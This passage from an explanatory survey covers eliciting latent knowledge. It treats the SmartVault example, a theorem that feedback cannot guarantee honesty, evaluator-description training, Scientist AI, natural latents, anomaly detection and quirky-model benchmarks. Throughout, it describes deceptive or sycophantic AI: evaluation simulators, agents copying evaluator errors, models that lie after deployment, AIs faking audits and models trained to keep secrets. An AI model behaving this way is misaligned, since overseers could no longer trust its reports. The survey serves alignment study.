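where *P*ₐ is the probability in the agent's own model of the world. An agent that gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, rain 0.2 and fog 0.2 is honest if it answers "sunny". Friedl and colleagues chose this definition partly because language models mostly make plain assertions. For the SmartVault it is rather weak, since a reporter that is 51% sure the diamond is safe can honestly answer "yes". The owner would also have to ask how likely a theft is.

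### When honest answers are true

A football referee can be honest and wrong for two reasons. In one of Friedl and colleagues' cases, the referee relies on assistants who are right 99% of the time but are mistaken this time. Nobody in the referee's position could have done better. In another case, the assistants are always right, but the referee wrongly believes they have been bribed and overrules their correct call. This referee has all the necessary information but a bad model of the world.

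Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide when neither problem arises. This requires that the agent be capable enough and that its observations settle the value of *Y*, so that an accurate model would give one value a probability of 1.

The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent that does well under every change of conditions must have learned how its environment works. If the agent's expected reward is never more than δ below the best possible, the probabilities in its model are wrong by at most *C* × δ, where *C* is a constant that depends on the environment. The agent therefore gives the true value of *Y* a probability of at least 1 − *C* × δ. If *C* × δ is below one half, the true value is the most probable one and the honest answer is true. If *C* were 10, for example, δ would have to be below 0.05.

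This holds for almost all environments in which the best policy must depend on how the environment behaves and the agent's answer doesn't affect anything else that its reward depends on. A weather quiz fits the second condition better than a vault whose owner acts on the agent's answers.

The result is encouraging because developers can't see what an agent believes, but they can sometimes check what is true. Rewarding true answers encourages honesty even when the agent is badly informed. If a league reviewed video after each match and rewarded the referee for every correct call, the referee's best policy would be to make the call that seemed most likely to be right.

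### Mistakes that an agent can learn

Developers have no infallible video review for the questions that matter most in ELK. Friedl and colleagues therefore add to the diagram an evaluator whose verdict decides the reward. In their example of the engineer who labels code, an agent earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the engineer's verdict and 0 otherwise.

If the engineer makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is provably dishonest. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the engineer's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose the engineer approves 70% of programs that contain a certain memory bug, and the agent recognises the bug. It earns an average of 0.7 by answering "correct" and 0.3 by answering "incorrect". An agent that maximises its reward will answer "correct" even though its own model gives "incorrect" a higher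 probability.

Random slips by the engineer don't make dishonesty the better strategy. If the engineer understands the bug but presses the wrong button 5% of the time, answering "incorrect" earns an average reward of 0.95. Honesty would still earn more reward than dishonesty if the engineer missed the bug 40% of the time and the agent couldn't predict when. But a more perceptive agent might notice that the engineer misses the bug in 90% of long programs and 10% of short ones. It would then earn the most reward by approving the long ones, so the same labels can reward a weak agent for honesty and a stronger one for dishonesty.

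### Why perfect feedback isn't enough

The main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make one elsewhere, such as an engineer who would approve a program with a very subtle flaw. An agent that aims at the truth and one that aims to match the engineer's judgments have exactly the same best policies in training.

An agent could have an accurate model of the world and always aim to give the answer the engineer would give. Friedl and colleagues call this an evaluation simulator, a broader term than human simulator because the evaluator needn't be a person. Such an agent earns the highest possible reward in training. When given the program with the subtle flaw, it knows that the code is wrong and that the engineer would approve it, so it answers "correct". If training could produce any robustly capable agent, it could produce this one.

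The theorem applies to training that is indifferent between robustly capable agents, which Friedl and colleagues define to mean that, for all the developers know, training might produce any of them. Once they have shown that an evaluation simulator is among the agents with a perfect score, it follows that the developers can't rule out getting one. The theorem is useful mainly because it covers every attempt to improve the labels. Each attempt leaves this possibility open unless the evaluator would be right in every situation the agent could meet, including those outside training.

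### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't give a probability of dishonesty. A training method that produced an honest agent 999,999 times in a million would still fail to guarantee honesty. The theorem doesn't rule out a very high probability of honesty, which may be good enough for choosing a reporter, as opposed to searching over plans.

Real training doesn't treat all agents with the same score equally, either. It favours some kinds of computation over others, and developers can add further biases, such as penalties on the reporter's structure. The paper's abstract describes the result more broadly, as ruling out certainty for any feedback-based training that depends only on behaviour. But even when developers reward only behaviour, the theorem wouldn't apply if they had good grounds for expecting the learning algorithm to find honest agents every time. The theorem doesn't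 rule out such grounds, but developers would still have to find them.

There is some evidence that learning biases can help. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, point to experiments in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of the weaker model's errors. This is compatible with the theorem about learnable mistakes, because the theorem covers only agents that have learned to earn the highest possible reward, and the strong models hadn't fully learned to predict their teacher. Honesty that depends on incomplete learning could disappear as training improves.

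Feedback could also depend on the agent's internal computation. A reward that detected how an evaluation simulator reaches its answers would distinguish the simulator from an honest agent. Friedl and colleagues suggest researching interpretability methods for this purpose, but their result doesn't show whether any would work.

In other ways, the theorem's setting is easier than the real one, yet perfect feedback still can't guarantee honesty there. The agent and the developers use the same set of variables, and every question clearly refers to one of them, so the agent never has to translate between different concepts. The questions are also limited to the values of variables, which includes "Is the feed live?" if the diagram has a node for it, but excludes general questions about what causes what.

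### Telling the model who is judging

One way to influence how a model generalises is to tell it how reliable each piece of feedback is. In evaluation-conditioned training, Harris and colleagues add a description of the evaluator to every training prompt. When they deploy the model, they describe a better evaluator than any used in training. They hope the model will associate each evaluator's flaws with that evaluator's description, and stop reproducing those flaws when the description changes.

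Describing an evaluator's known errors in the prompt could weaken the effect of mistakes that an agent can learn. Without these labels, an agent that has to reproduce an engineer's errors in training has no reason to stop later. If the prompt states that the engineer overlooks memory bugs, the agent can match those errors in training and still answer honestly when the prompt gives a different description.

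Harris and colleagues tested the method on political writing. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on responses that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from four political positions, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. During training, they gave one version of the model a correct description of each response's slant, another shuffled descriptions, and a third no descriptions. They then asked for responses that an unbiased evaluator would approve. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the model treated 1,350 pairs of opposing requests even-handedly.

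The other experiment used one-digit addition. A user proposed an answer, and Qwen 2.5 7B had to say whether it was correct. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing, where *s* represented how much the evaluator liked agreement. In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt showed it as a "suggestibility level" between 33% and 100%. At the end, the researchers set the level to 0%.

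| Measure | Before training | No description | Shuffled descriptions | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| False agreement with the user | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Accuracy on addition | 52.6% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |

Correct descriptions clearly helped in both experiments, and the shuffled versions show that extra text alone didn't cause the improvement. But the political model recovered less than half of the even-handedness it had lost through training on slanted responses, and Harris and colleagues caution that the judge may have favoured writing in the style of a related model. In the addition experiment, three of the nine models trained with correct descriptions remained sycophantic.

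The addition experiment is also easier than ELK. Contradicting a mistaken user scores higher than agreeing whenever *s* is below 1, which was true for half the range used in training. The model therefore had plenty of direct practice at giving honest answers under the stricter evaluators, and only had to continue the pattern. For the versions without a description, the two replies scored the same on average, so there was little pressure on those versions to improve. The researchers also chose which version of each model to keep by testing it at a suggestibility level of 17%, below anything in training. That requires knowing the right answers under a better evaluator, and the SmartVault's owner doesn't know them.

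### Can a model extrapolate to a perfect judge?

The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea in its 2022 contest. It imagined a series of increasingly careful evaluators, *H*(1), *H*(2) and so on, whose judgements eventually become correct. Developers train the model on the judgements of *H*(1) to *H*(*N*) and hope that it will generalise to the truth. The center objected that the model might instead learn to imitate *H*(*M*), an evaluator slightly better than *H*(*N*) but still fallible. If imitating *H*(*M*) is simpler and faster than honestly translating the model's knowledge, nothing in training favours the honest translation.

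Labelling each judgement with its evaluator's number makes this harder, because the model must reproduce each evaluator's particular errors. But the model could do that by learning how the dataset was produced. If asked for the judgement of evaluator number one million, it might treat the number as a typing error, since that is the most likely reason for it to appear in the data. The same problem arises with descriptions of sensors that nobody has built.

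Harris and colleagues discuss the objection that a model might use a description only to work out which real evaluator is judging it, and ignore descriptions that don't match any real evaluator. They expect the model to take even hypothetical descriptions somewhat seriously, because the descriptions in training were informative, but they remain uncertain.

Their political experiment partly supports them, since the new description helped even though no evaluator in training was unbiased. However, the model already knew how to write even-handedly, and people have a familiar word for it. "An evaluator who knows everything about the vault" could just as easily lead a model to imitate a very well-informed person. A model that would respond to that description by imitating such a person gives the same answers in training as one that would report what it knows, so the impossibility theorem still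 applies. Descriptions of the evaluator may make honesty more likely, but they don't guarantee it.

### Honesty by design

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose changing what the model learns to predict. Their design, Scientist AI, estimates how likely statements in ordinary language are to be true. It is the main project of LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both this paper and the impossibility theorem.

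Before training, a separate process rewrites the data to distinguish facts from claims. A direct measurement or a proven theorem appears as a plain statement. Almost everything else becomes a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. So "the diamond is safe" in a guard's log becomes "the guard wrote that the diamond is safe", which is true even if the guard was wrong.

The predictor should then give different answers to questions about the guard and questions about the diamond. Suppose it evaluates a plan for a hidden theft and gives the diamond a 1% chance of being safe. The guard writes "safe" 99% of the time when the diamond is there, and 95% of the time when a fake feed hides its absence. The probability that the guard will write "safe" is 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.95. But the owner is asking whether the diamond is safe, so the predictor should answer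 0.01.

Few records of everyday events would count as established facts, so the predictor needs another way to learn about such events. The design requires its explanation of why somebody made a claim to take into account whether the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues expect this to work because one fact can explain many records. If a thief took the diamond, that might explain an insurance claim, a police report and an unusual sale in another city. An explanation based only on what people tend to say would have to account for each record separately.

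This is a good reason to expect honest answers about events that leave traces in the data, but a weaker one for a theft that nobody ever discovers. The guard's log depends directly on what the guard believes, so a variable that tracked human belief would predict the log better than one that tracked the diamond. The predictor can represent the guard's belief in a separate statement, which reduces the pressure to confuse belief with fact, but something still has to determine what "the diamond is safe" means when the two differ. Bengio and colleagues rely on measurements, paraphrases, contradictions and other related statements to do this, and they describe their assumptions about this step as empirical premises that developers would have to test.

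### Does the theorem apply to Scientist AI?

Friedl and colleagues state that their results also cover systems that aren't agents, such as Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues avoid the theorem's conclusion by requiring a training objective that isn't indifferent. Their target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that ideal reasoning would give each statement, starting from a broad set of hypotheses and updating on all the data. They require the loss to be zero only if the predictor matches this target on every question it might receive. A predictor that substituted human opinion for fact would then have a higher loss wherever the two differed, including on questions people can't check.

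If developers could build such an objective, honesty and simulation would no longer score equally. But the paper states this as a requirement and doesn't provide a complete algorithm. Exact Bayesian reasoning takes far too much computation, so developers can't compute the right probability for each unobserved statement and penalise the difference. Until somebody shows how a practical objective can detect those errors, the design only moves the difficulty from the feedback to the objective.

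Bengio and colleagues also prove a result about overconfidence. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, they count it as a failure if the predictor gives a statement a probability above 0.95 when the ideal probability is below 0.9, and similarly near zero. With enough training, the share of deployment questions that produce such failures approaches zero. The proof is short because it assumes the predictor's probabilities approach the ideal ones on nearly all of those questions. Every failure involves a gap of more than 0.05, and the assumption makes such gaps increasingly rare. Rare failures could still matter in the SmartVault, where the search for plans might find the few that cause them.

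Bengio and colleagues also define honesty differently. They call a Scientist AI honest if it approximates the ideal probabilities without trying to influence anyone, whereas Friedl and colleagues require an answer to match the agent's own beliefs. Bengio and colleagues accept that a predictor might hold knowledge in its hidden layers that never reaches its answers, and that their design doesn't fully solve ELK.

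In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that a partial solution is enough for safety. The predictor can answer "true", "false" or "unknown". It might answer "unknown" about something it knows, but with enough data and computation its confident answers should be trustworthy. The AI's owner could therefore reject any plan that the predictor did not confidently call safe. Bengio concedes that, in the worst case, the predictor might reveal only what people could in principle have worked out themselves. The owner would then be safe but might have to reject the complicated plans that made the AI useful.

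### Would a dishonest predictor be rare?

Bengio and colleagues make a separate argument about predictors that would cause serious harm. It depends on training the predictor on a fixed set of data and never rewarding it for what happens after people use its answers. Without such a reward, they argue, nothing in training favors a predictor that deceives people to achieve some goal, and training is very unlikely to produce one by accident.

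Bengio uses the board game Go to illustrate how unlikely it is that misleading predictions would cause a disaster by chance. If only one move in a hundred is good enough at each turn, a player who moves at random for 100 turns has a chance of 0.01¹⁰⁰, or one in 10²⁰⁰, of getting them all right. A disaster would similarly require many errors that fit together.

The paper turns this into a bound:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

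Possible predictors are grouped by their training loss before training, and *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* is one in a trillion and *C* is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion.

This argument is more convincing for a predictor with a secret plan than for a human simulator. A human simulator also makes many errors that fit together, since it approves every theft that would fool a person, but those errors all follow from one simple rule. Training could favour that rule because it predicts what people write, even if training never rewarded causing harm. In that case *C* might be a trillion or more, and the bound would guarantee nothing.

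## What can be guaranteed if the model's concepts do not match ours?

Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem holds even when the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. A predictor that learned from camera footage may not share any variables with its owner. It might represent the vault as atoms, while the owner thinks of objects such as diamonds and doors. This difference between a model's concepts and human concepts is called an ontology mismatch.

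Christiano and colleagues find physical examples like this one useful but think they are unlikely in practice. They also expect translation to be relatively easy in such cases, because scientists are good at working out how familiar objects arise from smaller parts. An AI system might instead use higher-level concepts than ours, making long-term forecasts from principles about how ideas spread through a society without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where the model's categories may not be anything a person would recognise as a concept. They are unsure whether matching up the two sets of concepts accounts for 50% of the remaining difficulty of ELK or only 5%.

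The Game of Life is simple enough that we can write out a translation in full. A live cell survives a step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The glider, a pattern of five live cells, moves one cell diagonally every four steps. People who see only the number of live cells in each large block know the glider as an object of size five that drifts diagonally. The predictor's latent state is a list of possible histories of the whole grid, each with a probability, and has no such object in it.

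Suppose three histories fit the observations, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the five-cell pattern appears at a certain place in the first and third. A direct translator that has stored the pattern adds those two probabilities and reports a 70% chance of a glider there. A human simulator instead calculates the block counts and reports what people would infer from them.

### Giving people a better model

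Imitative generalization is meant to avoid the need to translate between the model's concepts and ours. It searches for a change to people's model of the world that would let them forecast best. To do this, it learns to predict what forecasts people would make after adopting each possible change, and penalises changes that they find implausible.

The penalty for strangeness doesn't guarantee that familiar concepts survive. Suppose one candidate model keeps diamonds and robbers, and another contains only particles and fields. The second loses 1,000 bits in the scoring because people find it strange, but gains 0.01 bits per frame because it predicts the footage slightly better. After 100,000 frames the two score equally, and with more footage the search will choose the second, which people can't use to label where the diamond is. The search might also keep the word "diamond" but change what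 it refers to, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

People could still study the strange model. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing us the code for a simulation we live in. Working out the code for ourselves might take tens of thousands of years. If we could watch it run, we might need only a few years to find where it represents everyday life, and the right translation might be obvious once we saw it. But Christiano and colleagues want a procedure that would recognise the right translation for any model, and they don't have one. Searching for a reporter whose answers look right could produce another human simulator.

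### Is there always something to translate?

Christiano and colleagues admit they have no general account of why a correct translation should exist. They start with cases like the Game of Life, where it is clear what an honest reporter would do.

The ELK problem offers some reason for optimism. It allows the predictor's concepts to be very alien, but it also supposes that the predictor knows whether the diamond is there and benefits from knowing. The predictor and the owner must therefore have something in common. One can argue that the concept must be useful to both for similar reasons, because both are tracking the same diamond. Someone who understood why "diamond" is useful to people could then look for the part of the predictor that does the same job.

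However, two systems can track the same thing in unrelated ways. Suppose two fans keep track of which city a singer is in during a tour. One checks the location of her phone, which works because nobody can get from Paris to Tokyo in an hour. The other reads concert listings, which works because singers usually honour their contracts. The fans name the same city almost every day, but understanding one fan's method would help little in understanding the other's. A predictor might likewise track the diamond through the behaviour of thieves, insurers and dealers, without representing an object that stays in place. Or it might calculate the path of every atom and never group the atoms into objects, even if doing so would save work.

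When the predictor's concepts do not match ours, there may be no natural way to pick out the direct translator without already knowing everything the predictor knows. A worst-case guarantee therefore can't assume a shared concept unless someone has shown that the predictor has one.

### When two models must share a concept

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that two models are certain to share a concept under certain conditions. They consider two observable parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and a latent variable Λ, which a model uses to explain them. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

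1. *Mediation.* Once we know Λ, *X*₁ and *X*₂ give no further information about each other: *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
2. *Redundancy.* We can work out Λ from either part alone: Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

The temperature of a gas is roughly a natural latent for two distant regions of a container. We can measure it in either region, and once we know it, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region reveals almost nothing about the other.

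Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, and that each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

Redundancy is enough because Bob's variable must contain all the information that *X*₁ and *X*₂ share. If it left any out, *X*₁ and *X*₂ would still be correlated given his variable. Alice's variable contains only information that both parts share, so Bob's variable determines it. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use *X*₁ as his variable. That satisfies mediation, since *X*₂ adds no information about *X*₁ once *X*₁ is known. Alice's variable must then be a function of *X*₁, and by the same argument it must be a function of *X*₂.

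### A coin-flip example

Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two flips of it. Alice's variable is the type of coin. She can learn it from either flip, and once she knows it, she learns nothing more about one flip by seeing the other. Bob's variable may describe how the mint stamped the coin, but if it fully explains why the flips agree, it also determines the coin's type.

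The guarantee weakens if the coin is merely biased. Suppose one type of coin lands heads 90% of the time, the other type 10%, and both are equally likely. Mediation still holds exactly, but one flip now leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the type, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. If Bob uses the first flip as his variable, Alice can't reliably work out the type from it.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also covers approximate cases like this one. The uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains once we know Bob's is at most

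ε₁ + 2ε₂,

where ε₁ measures how far Bob's variable falls short of mediation, and ε₂ is the uncertainty about Alice's variable after seeing only one of the two observables. With single flips, the limit is 0 + 2 × 0.47, or 0.94 bits. That is almost no guarantee, since Alice started with only one bit of uncertainty. If each observable is a batch of nine flips, one batch leaves only about 0.005 bits, and the limit falls to about 0.01.

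In Wentworth and Lorell's example, somebody flips a coin, whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The winning side is usually the same in both batches. It is likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which happens about 6% of the time. The result of one batch therefore leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the winner of the other, and the theorem implies that the coin's bias determines the winner to within about 0.12 bits.

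### What this means for the vault

A low average uncertainty, like a high average accuracy, can hide the cases that matter. If the predictor's latent state determines where the diamond is in 999 episodes out of 1,000, and leaves it as uncertain as a coin toss in the remaining one, the average uncertainty is only 0.001 bits.

The theorem also requires both models to make the same predictions, but the owner uses the predictor because its predictions are better. In the earlier example of a hidden theft, the predictor gave a 99.01% chance that the camera would show a diamond. The person, who couldn't follow the plan, would have said 50.5%.

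A more basic problem is that a natural latent has to be possible to determine from each observable alone. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the pictures from two cameras, a perfect fake leaves both exactly as they would be if the diamond were safe, so no function of either picture can reveal the theft. We could instead let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the contents of the room at two times. The diamond's presence might be a natural latent for those, but training on footage doesn't ensure that the predictor and the owner agree about what is in the room.

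Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell note that people would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. Their result is a good reason to expect different minds to share many concepts, but it doesn't give the owner a reporter.

### Checking for the usual reason

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) aims for a weaker guarantee that doesn't require a translation. Mechanistic anomaly detection checks only whether a model made a prediction for the usual reason. For the diamond, it would work like this:

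1. Collect reference episodes in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there.
2. Find an explanation of why the predictor forecasts that appearance.
3. When the predictor forecasts a diamond for a new plan, check whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast.

If the model does not confirm the ordinary explanation, the owner rejects the plan without having to learn what would have gone wrong. This would be enough for narrow elicitation, which requires only that the model never confirm that explanation when it is false.

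The explanation has to show how the network's weights and inputs produce the forecast. "Training rewarded accurate predictions" is true but useless here, because it would explain an accurate forecast of a faked video just as well. For a simple predictor, the explanation might be that diamonds are basic objects and objects stay where they are. For one that simulates physics, it might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

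A diamond normally stays on camera because its atoms stay in place, in an arrangement that small disturbances are too weak to break up. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture doesn't change, but the usual explanation no longer applies, because the atoms didn't stay in place. It would fail even if the fake were a perfect copy, atom by atom, because a huge disturbance would have happened to leave an identical arrangement behind. The Alignment Research Center suggests that if a robber could somehow leave the diamond on camera for the usual reason, we might as well say that the robber hadn't stolen it.

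The center also proposes a test in the Game of Life. One sensor reads the cell at position (25, 25) and another reads the cell at (75, 75). In every reference episode where the second sensor detects a live cell 200 steps after the first, one glider has travelled between them. In a new episode, two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing. The readings look the same, but a good detector should flag the new episode because the predictor computed them differently. An ordinary anomaly detector flags unusual inputs instead.

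### What would count as an explanation?

The center is looking for a heuristic argument, which is weaker than a proof, because nobody expects to prove that a huge physics simulator will keep diamonds in place. A heuristic argument treats quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a connection, and new information can overturn it.

An explanation must also divide into mechanisms, like the terms of a sum, so that the detector can measure how much each contributes. If an explanation could include or leave out individual episodes at will, someone could always construct one to fit the verdict they wanted. In 2022 the center had some candidate definitions of "explanation", but none was adequate.

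### When the reference episodes contain tampering

Even carefully chosen reference episodes may include some tampering, and the explanation would then include tampering among the usual reasons the diamond appears. The center proposes choosing a small ε larger than the share of episodes with a bad cause. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the diamond's appearances might then be the complete set of good reasons. If any such set fails to explain a new forecast, the detector treats the forecast as suspicious.

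In an invented example with 10,000 reference episodes and ε set at 0.2%, a set of reasons must explain at least 99.8% of the episodes.

| Why the diamond appears | Episodes | Share explained without this reason | Suspicious in a new episode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 7,000 | 30% | No |
| A bolted door stops the robber | 2,975 | 70.25% | No |
| An alarm scares the robber away | 15 | 99.85% | Yes |
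| Somebody tampers with the camera | 10 | 99.9% | Yes |

The detector flags both the tampering and the alarm, because it can't distinguish a rare good reason from a rare bad one. If 30 of the episodes had involved tampering, the other reasons would have explained only 99.7% of episodes, and the detector would have accepted tampering as normal. The owner could raise ε to 0.5%, but the detector would then also flag any harmless reason behind 50 or fewer episodes. In the center's own example, ε is one in a billion, but a billion equally common mechanisms keep objects in view, so the detector would flag each of them just as it flags tampering.

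The owner also has to set ε without being able to count the hidden thefts. If a weak AI ran the vault, a convincing fake would be less likely, but the reference episodes would contain fewer of the plans a stronger AI might use.

The center hoped the method would also catch a model that tells the truth in training to survive, then lies after deployment to pursue some goal of its own. Whether the method would catch it depends on how finely we describe the model's reasons. The lie is an anomaly if the usual reason for an answer is "the model believes it", but not if the usual reason is "this answer serves the model's goal", because the lie is then given for the same reason as the honest answers.

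### When the AI does something new and harmless

Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in any of the reference episodes, and then the vault catches a robber in a net. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason, so the detector may treat the net like a faked video. The owner could still use the AI for plans that work in familiar ways, even plans too complicated for people to follow, but might have to reject its most inventive defences.

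The center proposed adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. The diamond stays in place whether nobody comes or the net catches the robber, and its presence explains both the camera image and the weight on the plate. The detector would therefore check whether the two sensors agree for that reason, as they do in the reference episodes. A robber who tampers with the sensors has to fake both readings. Each fake explains its own reading, but the diamond's presence no longer explains why the readings agree, so the detector would flag the episode. Whether this works depends on how explanations divide into parts, and the center set the proposal aside until it had a better account of explanations.

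Another idea is to delete some steps from a plan and check whether the predicted sensor readings still agree, because half-finished tampering often shows. If the plan fakes both sensors, the predictor may forecast a diamond on camera but no weight on the plate. Deleting steps from an honest defence might lose the diamond, but the sensors would still agree. This test would cause false alarms when the robber is attacking the sensors and the vault is protecting them, because removing half of that protection makes them disagree too. It could also miss a plan that hires somebody to do the tampering, since deleting the hiring step removes all of the tampering.

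### Where the research stands

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center was working almost entirely on this approach. By 2025, it had turned to the more basic problem of using explanations to predict how a network behaves. Its paper *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out the matching sampling principle, a conjecture about estimating a network's average output. Roughly, given a suitable explanation of the network, some method that reasons from the network's structure should estimate this average at least as well as running the network on random inputs for the same amount of time.

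Knowing the structure behind a rare failure can greatly reduce the testing needed to estimate its probability. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the combined probability by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

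The center wants a method that never assumes a network will behave the same way on untested inputs as on tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, someone using ordinary sampling would estimate that its average output is 1. If the center's method started with an estimate of zero, it would adjust only for those hundred outputs until it had an explanation that covered the rest. The explanation could be as large and unreadable as the network because an algorithm would use it, so people wouldn't need to share the network's concepts. The center hopes to build the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself.

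Most progress so far has been on networks with random weights. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one of its algorithms estimates the average output of a simple kind of random network more efficiently than sampling does. The center has also launched a public contest to improve on its methods for such networks. Trained networks are harder, and in the talk *Low probability estimation*, the center's Jacob Hilton reported that in language models with one to four layers, methods that examined the models' internals beat simple sampling but not the best methods that used only inputs and outputs. Outside the center, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested anomaly detectors on larger models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* and found none that worked across all models and tasks.

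In the critique *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi, a former researcher at the center, asks which facts an explanation may assume. It has to assume some, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". At the time, the center also expected to assume facts such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. But if an explanation can assume that, it might also assume that the model tells the truth, which is what the owner needs to find out. A researcher at the center replied in 2026 that the center now aims to explain everything a network computes and to assume only facts about the outside data. This answers the objection better, but it makes the task much more ambitious.

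Mechanistic anomaly detection has become an optional part of the plan. *A Mike's-Eye View* reports that it has mostly been set aside for now, and that nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

Christiano (2026) announced his return as the center's director in *Returning to ARC*, which describes the program as a bet that everything a network does has a good explanation and a second bet that finding one is practical. He thinks the first is very likely true but gives the second less than a 50% chance. He gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He still believes that explanations would help developers train models according to why a result looks good, as the SmartVault requires. But the center has done little recent work on that step, because he expects finding the explanations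 to be the main difficulty.

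## How do methods perform when the hidden knowledge is known in advance?

The SmartVault's owner can't grade a reporter on hidden thefts, so researchers build test models whose knowledge they can confirm in some other way. They then apply an elicitation method without supplying the answers, and compare its results with what the model is known to know.

A reporter might track the truth, the model's belief, the model's usual answer, or what a person would say. A fair test has to include cases where these differ. Suppose a model has learned to state the opposite of whatever it believes about the diamond. It detects one hidden theft and says the diamond is still there, but a cleverer theft fools it, so it says the diamond is gone. The diamond is gone in both cases, and a person would say it is still there in both.

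| What a reporter might track | Theft the model detects | Theft that fools the model |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | Gone | Gone |
| The model's belief | Gone | There |
| The model's usual answer | There | Gone |
| What a person would say | There | There |

An honest reporter answers "gone" for the theft the model knew about and "there" for the one it missed. Neither theft alone distinguishes it from every other reporter, but the two together do. Researchers rarely look for the second kind of case in real tests because they usually grade answers against the truth. This credits a method for being right where the model was wrong, even though an honest reporter would repeat the model's mistake.

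### Models that err on cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic error when it mentioned Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. Given 37 + 25 = 72, the model should answer "false" for Alice and "true" for Bob. Its answers for Alice are evidence that it can still do the sum. The researchers made 96 such models, using 12 sets of questions and eight base models.

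The most demanding test applied probes trained on Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones. The score, known as AUROC, was the chance that a probe would rank a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, about 75% of the way from the first score to the second. Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth, but those on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answer.

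Contrast-consistent search covered 54% of that gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions. The lower figure was disappointing because the method's main attraction is that it can use unlabelled data.

This design distinguishes the truth from the model's usual answer, and it assumes, realistically, that people can label only easy questions. But because Alice is always right, a probe for "what Alice would answer" would score the same as a probe for the truth, so the design can't distinguish the truth from what a well-informed person would say.

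### Tampered measurements

The model in the benchmark that Roger and colleagues built in 2023 is trained to predict measurements, not to hide anything, so any knowledge of tampering is a by-product, as it would be in the SmartVault. A method's score is the chance that it ranks a case where the diamond is really there above one where tampering has produced the same readings. A reporter that accurately predicted only whether the checks would pass would do little better than guessing, so the benchmark tests whether a method goes beyond what a person who trusted the sensors would conclude.

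One technique trained a probe to recognise half-successful tampering, where the measurements disagreed, in the hope that the probe would also react when tampering fooled all of them. This worked best on a second dataset, of stories in which an AI system must meet a profit target and sometimes fakes the audit, but it was still far from perfect. No technique made much progress on a third dataset, which tested whether computer code was correct. Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault programs, but the paper is inconsistent about how good they were. They were well short of a classifier trained on the true labels according to its text, but close to it according to its summary table.

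The weakness of this design is that nobody can be sure what the model knows. Success with true labels proves that a model can learn to spot tampering, but the model may not have represented tampering beforehand. On the code dataset, the model wasn't very good even at predicting the test results, so it may have had little knowledge to elicit.

### Models that keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues planted secret knowledge in three kinds of model. One gives hints about a secret word but never states it. Another gives advice suited to a woman, or to a man, but denies knowing the user's gender. A third follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. They had already tried the secret-word model in a proof of concept, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025).

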